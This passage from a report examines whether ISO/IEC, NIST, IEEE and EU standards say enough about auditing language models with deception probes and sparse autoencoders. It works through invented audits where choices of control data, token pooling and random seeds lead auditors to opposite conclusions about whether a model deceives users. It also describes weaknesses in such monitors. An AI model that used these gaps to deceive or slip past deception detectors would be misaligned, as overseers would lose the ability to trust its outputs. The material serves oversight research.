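| 7.4.2 Evaluation of the explainability component | 11–13 | Testing whether the tool works | 5–8, 11–14 |
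| 7.7 Continuous validation, 7.8 Re-evaluation | 14–15 | Testing it again after an update | 9 |
| 8.5.3 Transparency requirements | 23 | The access to a model that a method needs | 1 |
| 9.2.5 Ablation | 26 | Removing a direction or latent to see what changes | 8 |
| 9.3.2 Global post hoc methods | 32–36 | Describing how a whole model represents a concept | 2, 3, 10 |
| Annex C Concerns and limitations | 61–64 | Reading too much into a score or a label | None directly |

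Probes and sparse autoencoders analyse a model after training, so an explanation built with them would be post hoc under ISO/IEC's definition. Whether it is also "global" depends on how the tool is used. ISO/IEC distinguish local from global explanations much as Phillips and colleagues do, so using a latent to explain one answer would be closer to the local methods in 9.3.1. TCAV, which measures how much a class such as "zebra" depends on a concept, would be a natural candidate for 9.3.2, though the heading alone doesn't show whether ISO/IEC included it.

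"Ablation" usually means removing part of a system and measuring the effect, as in amnesic probing or switching off a latent. ISO/IEC may use the word differently, for example to mean retraining a system without one of its components or inputs. The heading "Transparency requirements" is also ambiguous. It comes under technical constraints of the method, so it probably covers the information about a model that a method needs in order to work, and not necessarily anything an organisation must do.

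The page counts limit how detailed the text can be. Clause 7.4.2 has at most three pages on testing explanation methods of every type, and all the global post hoc methods share about four. The text on ablation starts and ends on page 26. Three pages could hold a procedure for one probe if they covered nothing else, but pages that cover every method in the catalogue could hardly include instructions for deception datasets, a rule for matching latents and a false-alarm limit. They do have room for general advice, such as testing an explanation on cases outside its training data.

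Two of the five abbreviations listed in ISO/IEC TS 6254 stand for versions of the contrastive explanations method, which explains a classification by what an input contains and what it lacks. Another stands for convolutional neural networks, a type of model common in image recognition. None is specific to language models or sparse autoencoders. This is weak evidence about what the catalogue covers, because the list also omits LIME and SHAP, which a catalogue of post hoc methods would normally include.

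BSI's launch statement is even less helpful. BSI names Google's What-If Tool, which lets users visualise a model's behaviour, and IBM's AI Fairness 360 as examples of explainable AI. The introduction to TS 6254 excludes the description of fairness frameworks from the document's scope, so at least one of BSI's examples may not be in it.

### The warnings in Annex C

The final draft of March 2025 lists the contents of Annex C in more detail than the published edition. It groups several warnings under human cognitive biases, including confirmation bias, over-interpretation and misinterpretation. Other groups cover "excessive persuasion", security, privacy and communication, with a heading for information overload.

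These subjects are relevant to work with sparse autoencoders. An auditor looking for deception among 100,000 latents may stop at the first one with a suitable label, which would be confirmation bias. Taking the label at face value would be over-interpretation, since Korznikov and colleagues got high label scores even from partly random autoencoders. A persuasive explanation is a particular risk because one of the objectives in the overview of TS 6254 is "strengthening the confidence in the system", and an attractive but mistaken label can do that as much as a correct one.

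The draft's table of contents lists every heading on cognitive bias under the same page number, so each bias gets perhaps a paragraph. The annex is informative, so its advice would not be binding. Researchers have turned some of the same concerns into tests that operators can run, such as the comparison with a partly random autoencoder in item 14. An auditor acting on the warning about over-interpretation could ask the developer for that comparison, but would have to decide independently how large the difference should be.

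## Do other ISO, IEC, IEEE and European standards come closer?

A probe is a classifier, and ISO/IEC published a technical specification on measuring classifiers, TS 4213, in 2022, three years before TS 6254. It defines a classifier as a trained model plus the mechanism that uses it to sort items into classes, which fits a probe with an alarm threshold. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TS 4213 : 2022* (2023) is an identical national edition. The specification contains "shall" provisions, so an organisation can claim to conform to it.

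### Measuring a probe as a classifier

TS 4213 forbids using any information from the test set to adjust hyperparameters, the settings that affect how a classifier learns. It does not mention layers, but the layer is a setting that a probe's operator has to choose, and so are the tokens and the rule for combining their scores. The operator would have to compare the options on separate validation data, instead of trying every layer on the test data and reporting the best. This settles the second half of item 3 on the checklist, which is about when the operator chooses the layer, but not which layers are acceptable. An operator who picks a poor layer in good faith still conforms.

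TS 4213 also forbids overlap between training and test samples, but near-copies can still appear in both. In ISO/IEC's example, a classifier has to tell native from non-native Spanish speakers using several recordings of each person. If the same person is in both sets, the classifier can recognise the voice instead of the accent. Likewise, if the operator generated the training and test texts from the same template, a deception probe could recognise the template instead of deception. ISO/IEC recommends avoiding this kind of leakage (a "should") but doesn't require it.

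A similar recommendation covers "channel effects", which are traces of how someone collected the data. If every cat picture is sharp and every dog picture is blurred, a classifier may learn to detect blur. ISO/IEC suggest balancing traits like blur across the classes. Von Klinski and colleagues used a similar method to obtain a probe that tracked truth instead of obedience.

For error rates, TS 4213 supplies formulas and advice on when to use them. It warns that AUROC is a poor choice when one class is much rarer than the other. Measures based on precision, the share of alarms that are real, suit that case better:

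$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{true alarms} + \text{false alarms}}$$

A probe that catches 95% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1% has a precision of 99% if half the test set is deceptive, but only about 9% if one answer in a thousand is. ISO/IEC require anyone who makes performance claims to account for the number and distribution of the test samples, so the developer would have to account for the even split. They don't require an estimate of how common deception is in real use, which item 7 also calls for.

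TS 4213 also warns about running many statistical tests at once. If an operator runs $m$ independent tests at significance level $\alpha$ and there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false finding is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

With a significance level of 5% and 32 layers, the chance of at least one false positive is 81% if the tests are independent. ISO/IEC call the remedy in TS 4213 the Bonferroni correction, but the steps they give are those of Holm's procedure, which is less strict. Suppose three comparisons have p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 (lower values are stronger evidence of a real difference). The ordinary Bonferroni correction compares each with 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and counts only the first as significant. The steps in TS 4213 compare them with 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05 in turn and count all three as significant. Holm's procedure is sound, but a regulator who reads "Bonferroni-corrected"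 should ask which version the operator used.

The reporting clause in TS 4213 would help a regulator most if it were binding. ISO/IEC only recommend reporting the source, size and composition of the training and test data, how testers established the correct labels, and the numbers of right and wrong classifications at representative thresholds. A developer could therefore leave its probe's false alarms out of the report and still claim to conform.

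TS 4213 doesn't include a causal check. An ordinary classifier such as a spam filter hardly needs one, because it judges emails and not the internal state of another model. TS 4213 is also of little use for sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations and don't sort anything into classes. It would apply if an auditor used a single latent as a detector and treated every text that activates it as deceptive. The auditor could then count misses and false alarms as for a probe, but TS 4213 wouldn't cover the dictionary size, the seeds or the labels.

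ISO has sent its members a draft International Standard, ISO/IEC DIS 4213, for comment and vote, and it will replace the 2022 specification. Serbia's standards institute lists the draft as registered on 29 May 2026 in ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 4213*, and Germany's published a July edition, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 4213* (2026). The new title adds regression, clustering and recommendation to classification. None of these tasks describes a sparse autoencoder well, and the wider scope makes instructions for one kind of classifier less likely.

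### From an overview to rules for particular methods

SC 42's series on the robustness of neural networks began with a survey of methods and has moved on to rules for particular ones. The first part, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (ISO, 2021), is a technical report that gives an overview of existing ways to assess robustness. The second part (ISO, 2023) is an International Standard on formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how a network behaves. It contains both "recommendations and requirements", as planned in the draft (ISO, 2022).

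One requirement concerns stability, the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. Whoever sets a stability criterion has to define the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property they expect to hold. For a linear probe, the proof takes one line. Suppose rounding changes each number in the activation by at most $\varepsilon$. The score before the sigmoid then changes by at most

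$$|\Delta z| = \Big|\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i\Big| \le \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

With weights (2, −1) and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the score can change by at most 0.3. A text that scores 1.5 against an alarm level of 1 will therefore raise the alarm on any machine that stays within this rounding error. An operator could use such a proof to set a tolerance for item 1, but the proof would not show that the alarm is related to deception. Proofs about the language model itself are much harder because formal methods scale badly.

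The third part, on statistical methods, is more relevant to probes. The draft, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, is dated 8 December 2025 (ISO, 2025). ISO now lists voting as closed, but it is still a draft. It would have an organisation measure performance under expected and unexpected conditions and compare the difference with a limit. The organisation "shall" set that limit before the assessment and "shall" consider the system robust if the loss of performance stays below it. The draft refers to TS 4213 for the choice of metric.

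Setting the limit in advance prevents an operator from moving it after a bad result, but the choice of metric can still decide the outcome. In Shire and Kim's worst case, a model update sharply raised a probe's false-alarm rate but barely changed its AUROC. If an operator treated the updated model as the unexpected condition, chose AUROC as the metric and allowed a loss of 0.05, the probe would count as robust under the draft. If the operator instead chose the false-alarm rate and allowed a rise of one percentage point, the probe would fail badly.

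The draft is stronger on what happens after the first test. Organisations would have to collect representative data at regular intervals that depend on the risk, and apply the same limits as before. If a network keeps learning, they would have to test it on both old and new data. They should also check the effect of any change in numerical precision at deployment. Item 9 needs rules of this kind, though an operator would have to apply them to the probe as well as the language model.

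Some of the test data in ISO's draft consist of pairs that differ in only one respect. For a deception probe, a pair might be an honest statement on its own and the same statement spoken by a character in a story. If the probe flags only the second, it is reacting to fiction. The draft describes this format but doesn't list the pairs that any particular tool needs.

The draft also refers readers to TS 6254 for techniques that measure how much each input influences an output. It warns that people interpret such results subjectively and that generalising from a few inputs amplifies their bias. These techniques concern a network's inputs, not its activations, but the warning applies equally to an auditor who reads a few texts and decides what a latent represents.

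The table compares TS 4213 and the draft with the first nine items of the checklist. Neither document has rules for items 10 to 14.

| Item | TS 4213 | Draft 24029-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Access to activations | Same hardware and system software throughout ("shall"); nothing on access | Check changes in precision ("should"); nothing on access |
| 2. Training data | No overlap with test data ("shall"); report source and size ("should") | Describe the data ("shall") |
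| 3. Layer | No tuning on test data ("shall"); no range | Nothing |
| 4. Tokens | No tuning on test data ("shall"); no method | Nothing |
| 5. Control data | Account for number and distribution ("shall") | Represent the intended use ("shall") |
| 6. Threshold | Report results at representative thresholds ("should") | A limit on lost performance, set in advance ("shall"), but no alarm level |
| 7. Error rates | Formulas, with significance tests ("should") | Metrics that suit the task ("shall") |
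| 8. Causal check | Nothing | Nothing |
| 9. Validation after an update | Mentioned only as a possible purpose | Repeat the original validation ("shall") |

### Transparency, management and general testing

Three other ISO/IEC projects sound relevant but are more general. ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of the information different people may need about an AI system. A developer could use it to decide where to document a probe, but it doesn't explain how to run one.

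ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, requires an organisation to decide what to measure and which methods will give valid results. An auditor could therefore ask a developer for its written procedure for running a probe and check that staff followed it, but the developer decides what the procedure contains.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems and builds on the general software-testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119. ISO reproduces the 29119 definition of "white-box" testing, which could mislead people who work with probes. In white-box testing, the tester derives the tests from the structure of the software, for example by making sure that every branch of a program runs at least once. A deception probe reads a model's internals, but its operator derives the test texts from a definition of deception. Under the 29119 definition, a developer could truthfully report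 white-box testing without ever recording an activation.

### The IEEE standards

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) writes standards separately from ISO and IEC. IEEE 2894-2024 is a guide to an architectural framework for explainable AI. IEEE guides offer alternatives and don't impose requirements, so this one could not settle a checklist item by itself.

IEEE P2976 is more ambitious and aims to define what a system must do to count as explainable. The "P" marks a project, not an approved standard, and it is unclear whether the work is still active. One difficulty for the project is that researchers have no universal score for explanations and judge them by several attributes, such as faithfulness and stability, as Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey, *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*.

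IEEE 7001-2021 sets graded levels of transparency for autonomous systems. The levels are defined for different audiences, including users and accident investigators, so that an assessor can determine which level a system reaches. They are closer to verifiable requirements than anything in the public text of TS 6254. But they mostly concern what information or explanation is available, and a developer could still make available the scores of a probe with no predictive value.

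*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, August 2026) cites IEEE 7001 as evidence that explainability standards are needed and concludes that no universally applicable guide to building explainable systems exists. It first defines an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding, which might include a persuasive falsehood, and later proposes adding correctness to the definition.

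### What car safety standards ask of an explanation

Car makers must argue that a vehicle is safe before selling it, and their standards describe the evidence in unusual detail. ISO/PAS 8800:2024, which covers AI in road vehicles, treats explainability as a safety-related property, according to *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026). The paper extracts demands for explanatory evidence from this specification and three other publications: ISO 26262 on functional safety, ISO 21448 on hazards that can arise without any fault, and AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine-learning safety.

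They found each clause that calls for explanatory evidence, turned it into a testable criterion and assigned it to one of seven stages, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 requires a safety analysis to identify the faults and errors in a chain from a triggering condition to a hazard, so the criterion is that the method's output contains a directed causal path. SHAP fails this criterion because it outputs a ranked list of inputs, which has no directed links from cause to effect even if the ranking is accurate.

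They ended up with 19 criteria and scored six classes of method on each, giving 2 points if the type of output could satisfy the criterion, 1 if it partly could and 0 if it could not. For a stage with $|C|$ criteria, they compared the best causal method with the best of the others:

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma_{\text{causal}} - \sigma_{\text{other}}}{2|C|}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a method's total score for the stage. Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is 8. A structural causal model, which maps how variables affect one another, scored 8, and the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, scored 3. The gap was 5/8, or 62.5%. Incident investigation and data management both had gaps of 50%. Causal methods had no advantage at the other four stages, which include run-time monitoring.

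These scores don't measure whether an explanation is true, as Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted a causal model to data from 1,996 driving clips with seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog and changes in brightness. At their main significance level, the model had a path from only three of the seven to errors in the car's trajectory, although a simple before-and-after comparison showed effects from all seven. When they tried to diagnose the cause of a failure from its downstream effects, they were right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% they would have got by always guessing the most common cause.

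The criteria also depend on interpretation. Where a standard calls for causal evidence, Priyadershi and colleagues take this to mean evidence about what would happen if someone intervened. They concede that an engineer might read the same clause as requiring only a well-reasoned account, which more methods could supply. They did the scoring themselves, and all four work for NVIDIA, which supplied the driving data and the model. Independent raters have not yet checked the scores, though changing any single score by one step would not change which three stages favour causal methods.

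None of the six method classes is a probe or a sparse autoencoder. A deception probe would probably score well on the criteria for run-time monitoring, which require a signal that is available while the system runs and can detect anomalies. It would fail the criterion for a causal path, as would a list of active latents, because neither identifies which event caused which. If the operator removed a direction or switched off a latent and measured the change in behaviour, the result could meet the criterion for a quantified effect. As Priyadershi and colleagues read them, the car standards support item 8 of the checklist more strongly than any other document here, but they don't specify which intervention to use on a language model or how large the effect must be.

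### Europe's duty to interpret outputs correctly

The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes a legal duty on providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring. Article 14(4)(c) requires them to enable the people who oversee such a system to "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the interpretation tools available, which could include a probe. The word "correctly" arguably rules out a misleading explanation, since an overseer who relies on one will misread the output. But the article sets no threshold for fidelity, so a provider can't tell from it how often a probe may be wrong. Leue and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found the Act too abstract to yield specific metrics for explainability.

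The missing detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these translate legal requirements into technical specifications. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, does most of this work for the AI Act. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A rule on fidelity in one of these standards would therefore have more legal weight than the same rule in TS 6254.

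JTC 21 first put logging, transparency and human oversight into a single draft, which ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025) describes as setting "high-level horizontal requirements". The committee has since split it into three parts:

| Draft | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Serbian enquiry opened on 28 May 2026 and was due to close on 27 July |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development |
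| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Published in Germany on 7 August 2026; German enquiry ran until 7 October |

ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026) gives the dates for logging, and DIN (2026) gives those for human oversight. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists all three parts as under development, but lists EN 18286, on quality management under the AI Act, as published.

The human oversight draft is the natural place for a rule on what "correctly interpret" means. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives that draft's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector, and StandICT.eu describes the transparency draft in the same terms. Unlike the Act, both drafts can therefore give providers requirements that an assessor can check. A requirement to tell overseers about a tool's known error rates would fit this scope, but a rule about which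 layer to read would not, because the drafts also cover systems with no language model.

A developer who uses a probe on a general-purpose model might not have to follow these standards, because Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems.

JTC 21 may also have little opportunity to add detail before publication. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional, temporary measure that lets them skip the final vote on an AI standard if the public enquiry is positive. JTC 21 then addresses the enquiry comments in the next version. If the human oversight draft takes this route, JTC 21 would have to wait until the second edition to add a fidelity threshold requested in the enquiry, even if it agreed with the request.

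## Can two auditors follow these documents and still disagree?

Two auditors can both follow these documents and still disagree. The documents leave enough choices open that one auditor could clear a model while the other reports that it lied thousands of times.

### What the documents cover

The table sets the fourteen checklist items against the documents. TS 4213, on measuring classifiers, represents the remaining standards because it fits a probe best and ISO/IEC have already published it. Each mark gives the strongest provision on any part of the item:

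- Required: a "shall".
- Recommended: a "should", or an action that NIST suggests.
- Named only: a mention of the subject or of a relevant test, with no advice to use it.
- Silent: nothing on the subject.
- Text not seen: any provision would be in the clauses of TS 6254 that ISO/IEC only sell.

| Item | NIST IR 8312 | NIST's other documents | TS 6254 | TS 4213 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Access to activations | Silent | Silent | Text not seen | Required |
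| 2. Training data | Silent | Recommended | Text not seen | Required |
| 3. Layer | Silent | Silent | Text not seen | Required |
| 4. Tokens | Silent | Silent | Text not seen | Required |
| 5. Control data | Silent | Recommended | Text not seen | Required |
| 6. Threshold | Named only | Recommended | Text not seen | Recommended |
| 7. Error rates | Named only | Recommended | Text not seen | Recommended |
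| 8. Causal check | Named only | Named only | Text not seen | Silent |
| 9. Validation after an update | Silent | Recommended | Text not seen | Named only |
| 10. Dictionary size and sparsity level | Silent | Silent | Text not seen | Silent |
| 11. Seeds and repeat runs | Silent | Recommended | Text not seen | Silent |
| 12. Labelling | Silent | Silent | Text not seen | Silent |
| 13. Test for missed cases | Silent | Silent | Text not seen | Silent |
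| 14. Random baseline | Named only | Silent | Text not seen | Silent |

All five requirements are in TS 4213, and none of them fully settles its item. For the layer and the tokens, the requirement bans tuning with test data, but an auditor can still pick any layer. ISO/IEC (2022) also recommends reporting the value of each setting, so a regulator would probably learn which layer each auditor used, but not which choice was better.

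The only requirement ("shall") for control data is to account for the test samples. Choosing test data that is "representative of the intended use of the system" is a recommendation ("should").

Most of the recommendations in the NIST column come from the Playbook, whose contents NIST describe as "suggested tactical actions".

The TS 6254 column is the same in every row because any rule on these items would be in clauses 7 to 9. The example below assumes that those clauses contain no binding rule on layers, tokens or control data, which is likely given their length.

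### Two auditors, one model, a million messages

In a hypothetical audit, two auditors each train a deception probe on the same model and run it on the same million messages. The developer markets the model as an office assistant, but one message in ten is a story a user asked for. Nearly all the messages are honest, so nearly every alarm is false, but neither auditor knows this.

Both auditors use the same training data, so their results can't differ because of the pair of instructions used in training, which was the largest source of variation that Natarajan and colleagues found. Their other settings come from published work. Auditor A reads layer 20 and averages over the tokens, as Natarajan and colleagues did. Auditor B reads layer 27 and takes the highest token score, as in *AgentDecept*. Each picked the layer on separate validation data.

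How the auditors combine token scores can change whether a story is flagged. Suppose a character in a 200-token story tells a lie that takes up ten tokens. Those ten score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, so the average is 0.14 and the highest score is 0.9. With an alarm level of 0.5, only Auditor B's rule, which uses the highest score, would flag the story.

Each auditor then collects 1,000 messages known to be honest and sets the threshold so that ten of them raise an alarm, a false alarm rate of 1%. Auditor A's control data contain 900 office messages and 100 stories, the same mix as the real messages. Auditor B uses only office messages, because the developer says the model is for office work.

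On the million messages, Auditor A's probe raises false alarms at the expected rate of 1%, which gives 10,000 flags. Auditor B's probe also flags 1% of the office messages, but it flags 31% of the stories:

$$0.01 \times 900{,}000 + 0.31 \times 100{,}000 = 9{,}000 + 31{,}000 = 40{,}000$$

Its real false-alarm rate is therefore 4%, although Auditor B measured 1%.

Auditor A reports that the probe flagged about as many messages as false alarms alone would produce, and that the audit found no evidence of deception. Auditor B expected 10,000 false alarms but got 40,000 flags, and reports that the model probably deceives users in about 3% of its messages.

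Calculating a confidence interval would make Auditor B more confident, but the calculation assumes that the control messages are a random sample of the messages under audit, and Auditor B's sample contains no stories. With ten alarms in 1,000 control messages, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%, or at most about 18,000 false flags in a million messages. The total of 40,000 flags is far above that.

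Auditor A reached the right conclusion on fairly weak evidence. The same interval applies, so as few as 5,000 of the 10,000 flags could have been false alarms, and several thousand could have been real lies.

The table lists the points where the auditors made a choice, with the nearest rule for each.

| Choice | Auditor A | Auditor B | Nearest rule | Does it decide the matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
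| Layer | 20 | 27 | TS 4213: no tuning on test data ("shall") | No. Both used validation data |
| Combining tokens | Average | Highest score | The same | No, for the same reason |
| Control data | Office messages and stories | Office messages | TS 4213: represent the intended use ("should") | No. Both can defend their choice |
| Threshold | 1% of control data | 1% of control data | NIST Playbook: define acceptable limits (suggested) | No. Both set the same limit |
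| Interpreting the total | Compares it with 1% | Compares it with 1% | NIST Playbook: check that measurements hold in other contexts (suggested) | Only if Auditor B thinks of stories as another context |

The choice of control data matters most here. Auditor B's control data represented the intended use as the developer described it, but it needed to match the messages people actually sent. Making the recommendation in TS 4213 binding would therefore not be enough. The draft robustness standard 24029-3 has a binding version of that recommendation, but it also refers to the intended use.

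In the Playbook, NIST also expects organisations to document the risks and characteristics that they will not or cannot measure. A line such as "we did not test the probe on fiction" would have warned the regulator, but Auditor B could have written it only after noticing the gap.

TS 4213 requires anyone who compares several models to test them all on the same data, which could have exposed the problem. But each auditor assessed only one probe, so the rule did not apply. It would apply if the regulator commissioned a comparison of the two probes. If the shared test set had the real mix of messages, the regulator would see false-alarm rates of 1% and 4% and could explain the conflicting reports. Both probes could still look equally good if the test set contained no stories.

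A competent auditor might also read some of the flagged messages. About 39 of every 50 messages flagged by Auditor B's probe would be stories, which the auditor would easily notice. Reading them would catch the error in this audit, but nothing in the four columns requires it. It would help less if the false alarms had no visible pattern.

Even after finding the mistake, Auditor B would have a difficult choice, because raising the threshold until the probe flags only 1% of honest messages would also make it miss more lies. In *AgentDecept*, the falsification probe caught all 37 deceptive episodes at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only seven at 1%. The acceptable rate depends on how much harm a missed lie would do, and none of the published rules sets that rate.

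Auditors with identical settings could still report different rates if they count different things. *AgentDecept* measures false alarms per turn of an agent's work but detections per episode, and an episode can have up to 60 turns. In the invented audit, suppose the million messages form 50,000 conversations of 20 messages each. If false alarms are independent and occur in 1% of messages, the share of conversations with at least one is

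$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

Two auditors could report false-alarm rates of 1% and 18% and both be correct. ISO/IEC TS 4213 defines the rate as false alarms divided by all negative samples, but doesn't specify whether a sample is a message or a conversation.

The size of the gap in the example, 1% versus 4%, is an assumption, but the documents leave auditors free to produce such a gap. The example relies on a probe that reacts strongly to fiction, as researchers have often observed, and on control data that contain no fiction. The choice of layer hardly matters in the example. Natarajan and colleagues attributed only 5.8% of the variation to the layer even in the larger of their two models, though they compared few layers. They attributed 0.6% or less to which tokens the probe read, but did not compare averaging with taking the highest score.

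### Two sparse autoencoders

In a second invented case, the same auditors train sparse autoencoders on the same activations, with the same dictionary size and sparsity level. Only the random seed differs. Auditor A finds a latent labeled "statements meant to mislead the reader", with a label score of 0.87, and reports that the model has an internal representation of deception. Auditor B searches every label, finds nothing similar, and reports that the search found no such representation.

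Auditor A's high score does not resolve the disagreement, because Paulo and Belrose found that latents with no counterpart in another run can also have high-scoring labels. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often latents reappear on GPT-2, and at their average rate a second auditor would fail to find one latent in four.

The average may overstate the risk for a latent like this one. Most latents in that experiment reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The unstable latents more often responded to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. GPT-5 could classify latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. A latent for misleading statements seems more like the stable kind, but one auditor with one autoencoder cannot confirm that.

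The auditors could also disagree if they used different types of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between random seeds for autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty than for those that keep only the $K$ largest latent activations.

The provision in the table that comes closest to addressing the random seed is NIST's suggestion to test explanations for consistency. An auditor could follow it by training a second autoencoder with a different seed, which might reveal that the latents change. But the auditor would still have to choose how similar two latents must be to count as the same, and how many training runs are enough. TS 4213 covers how well a latent classifies texts, so it does not help when auditors disagree about whether the latent exists.

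### Are general documents meant to leave this open?

NIST and ISO/IEC can reasonably reply that they never set out to explain how to run a probe. Phillips and colleagues write that "one-size-fits-all explanations do not exist". ISO/IEC similarly hold in TS 6254 that the appropriate way to achieve explainability depends on the context and the people involved. On this view, a general document should be neutral between methods, and instructions for a particular method belong in a more specific document.

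Neutrality has practical advantages. If Phillips and colleagues had made the TCAV procedure a rule in 2021, people who probe language models might now have to train their classifiers against hundreds of sets of random pictures. A rule that prescribed linear probes would also prevent a developer with a better kind of detector from conforming. And some readers of a general document will never use either tool. A bank that explains its loan decisions with a small decision tree, for example, would have no use for a rule about layers.

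The two-level arrangement also exists in practice, in SC 42's robustness series.

It would be unfair to fault the four principles or TS 6254 for omitting items such as the layer, the tokens, the dictionary size and the labelling of latents, because these apply only to certain tools.

The reply is much weaker for control data, error rates and repeat runs. Any tool that raises alarms can raise false ones, so a rule about measuring them need not favour one method. Suppose a general document required operators to measure false alarms on known honest cases, in the same mix as the inputs they report on. Auditor B would then have included 100 stories in the control data and found 40 alarms in 1,000 messages, a rate of 4%. Auditor B would have expected the 40,000 flags, and both auditors would have reported no evidence of deception, even if they still used different layers and different ways of combining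 tokens.

Such a rule would take some effort to follow, because someone would have to establish that each control message was honest. The operator could not use a random sample of the million messages as control data, since any lies in it would count as false alarms and push the threshold up. ISO/IEC TS 4213 already recommends that testers establish reliable labels, and it mentions Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far labellers agree beyond chance, but it does not set a minimum.

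A general rule could also help with the autoencoders. It could require the operator to repeat any method that starts from random values and report how often the main finding recurs. Without mentioning latents or seeds, this rule would have made Auditor A check whether the deception latent appeared in a second run. TS 4213 already contains a similarly general binding rule, which forbids tuning on test data for every kind of classifier.

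The reply also holds only if the more specific documents exist. For probes, TS 4213 covers how to measure a classifier but not how to build one from a model's activations. None of the documents in the table gives a procedure for sparse autoencoders. Each developer who needs a procedure for applying TS 6254 therefore has to write their own.

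## What procedures have researchers and laboratories proposed, and is it too early to fix one?

Interpretability researchers have begun to write their own instructions. One of the main proposals sets minimum scores for a probe, and others list checks for an auditor to make, but none is a complete operating procedure.

### Guidelines open to public revision

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of how a neural network had learned group operations, a generalised form of arithmetic. A third paper later found that each explanation was partly right, but that the two were not comparable because of how the teams had run their experiments. A regulator who read only one of the first two papers would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

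Lan and colleagues pair common mistakes with checks for an auditor to make. The table gives their examples for particular methods. Sparse decomposition includes sparse autoencoders, and steering means altering a model's activations to change its output.

| Method | Common mistake | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Taking a correlation for a cause | Whether the researchers followed up with causal interventions |
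| Activation patching | Relying on one choice of altered prompt | Whether they used several sets of prompts and tracked how the results varied |
| Sparse decomposition | Overlooking cases where a latent stays inactive | How many cases the latent catches, and whether more specific latents have taken over the rest |
| Steering | Assuming that it will work on unfamiliar inputs | Whether they tested it on varied benchmarks |

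Under other guidelines, the auditor checks whether a latent reappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder, and whether the method gives equally convincing results on a random model. These checks correspond to items 11 and 14 of the checklist. Lan and colleagues don't specify how many training runs are enough or how much more convincing the results on the real model must be. They offer the guidelines as high-level examples for others to refine.

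Their most detailed guidance covers activation patching. A researcher runs a model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted version in which some key words are different. The researcher then copies the activation of one component $k$ from the normal run into the corrupted run and measures how far the model's performance $F$ recovers:

$$\Delta(k) = F_{\text{patched}}(k) - F_{\text{corrupted}}$$

A large $\Delta(k)$ suggests that the component contributes to the behaviour.

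Lan and colleagues illustrate how to audit such a study with an invented example, in which a model flags possible heart attacks in short patient descriptions. The auditors define the behaviour, record the exact model version, code and random seeds, and read a sample of the corrupted prompts. They rerun part of the study with new seeds and get similar results. Then they notice that the researchers measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead use the difference between the model's raw scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have little or no effect, so they reject the study's main claim.

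The two measures can disagree if the model has other possible answers. Suppose its raw scores are 1 for "urgent", 1 for "non-urgent" and 3 for "unclear". The probability of "urgent" is then

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{1}+e^{3}} \approx 0.11$$

If patching lowers the score for "unclear" to 0, the probability of "urgent" rises to 0.42, even though the model still scores "urgent" no higher than "non-urgent". An auditor who only reran the original code would have reproduced this mistake.

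Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop the guidelines on a public platform. Anyone could propose a guideline on its own page, and others would attach experiments for or against it. Professional auditors could then consult the page when choosing their rules. The platform does not yet have users, and Lan and colleagues advise against trusting an audit system before people have tested it in practice. Continuous revision would also create a problem for regulators. Two auditors could follow different versions of the same page, so an audit report would have to cite a dated version.

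### Five tests of an explanation

Barez and colleagues describe the proposal by Lan and colleagues as largely conceptual, even though three people, including Barez and Lan, worked on both papers. Their survey offers something more concrete, a framework that tests an explanation in five ways:

- whether it credits the right parts of the model (attribution faithfulness)
- how much of the behaviour it covers (completeness)
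- whether it survives changes such as a new seed or a paraphrase (stability)
- whether the parts it names cause the behaviour (causal validity)
- whether it helps people predict or fix what the model does (human interpretability)

The operator first defines the model, layer, behaviour and criteria for success, then chooses baselines such as random directions. The operator then runs the method with different seeds and settings, calculates all five kinds of score, and reports them all, including unfavourable ones. Barez and colleagues recommend refitting a probe on different samples of the training data and testing whether its direction has a specific causal effect.

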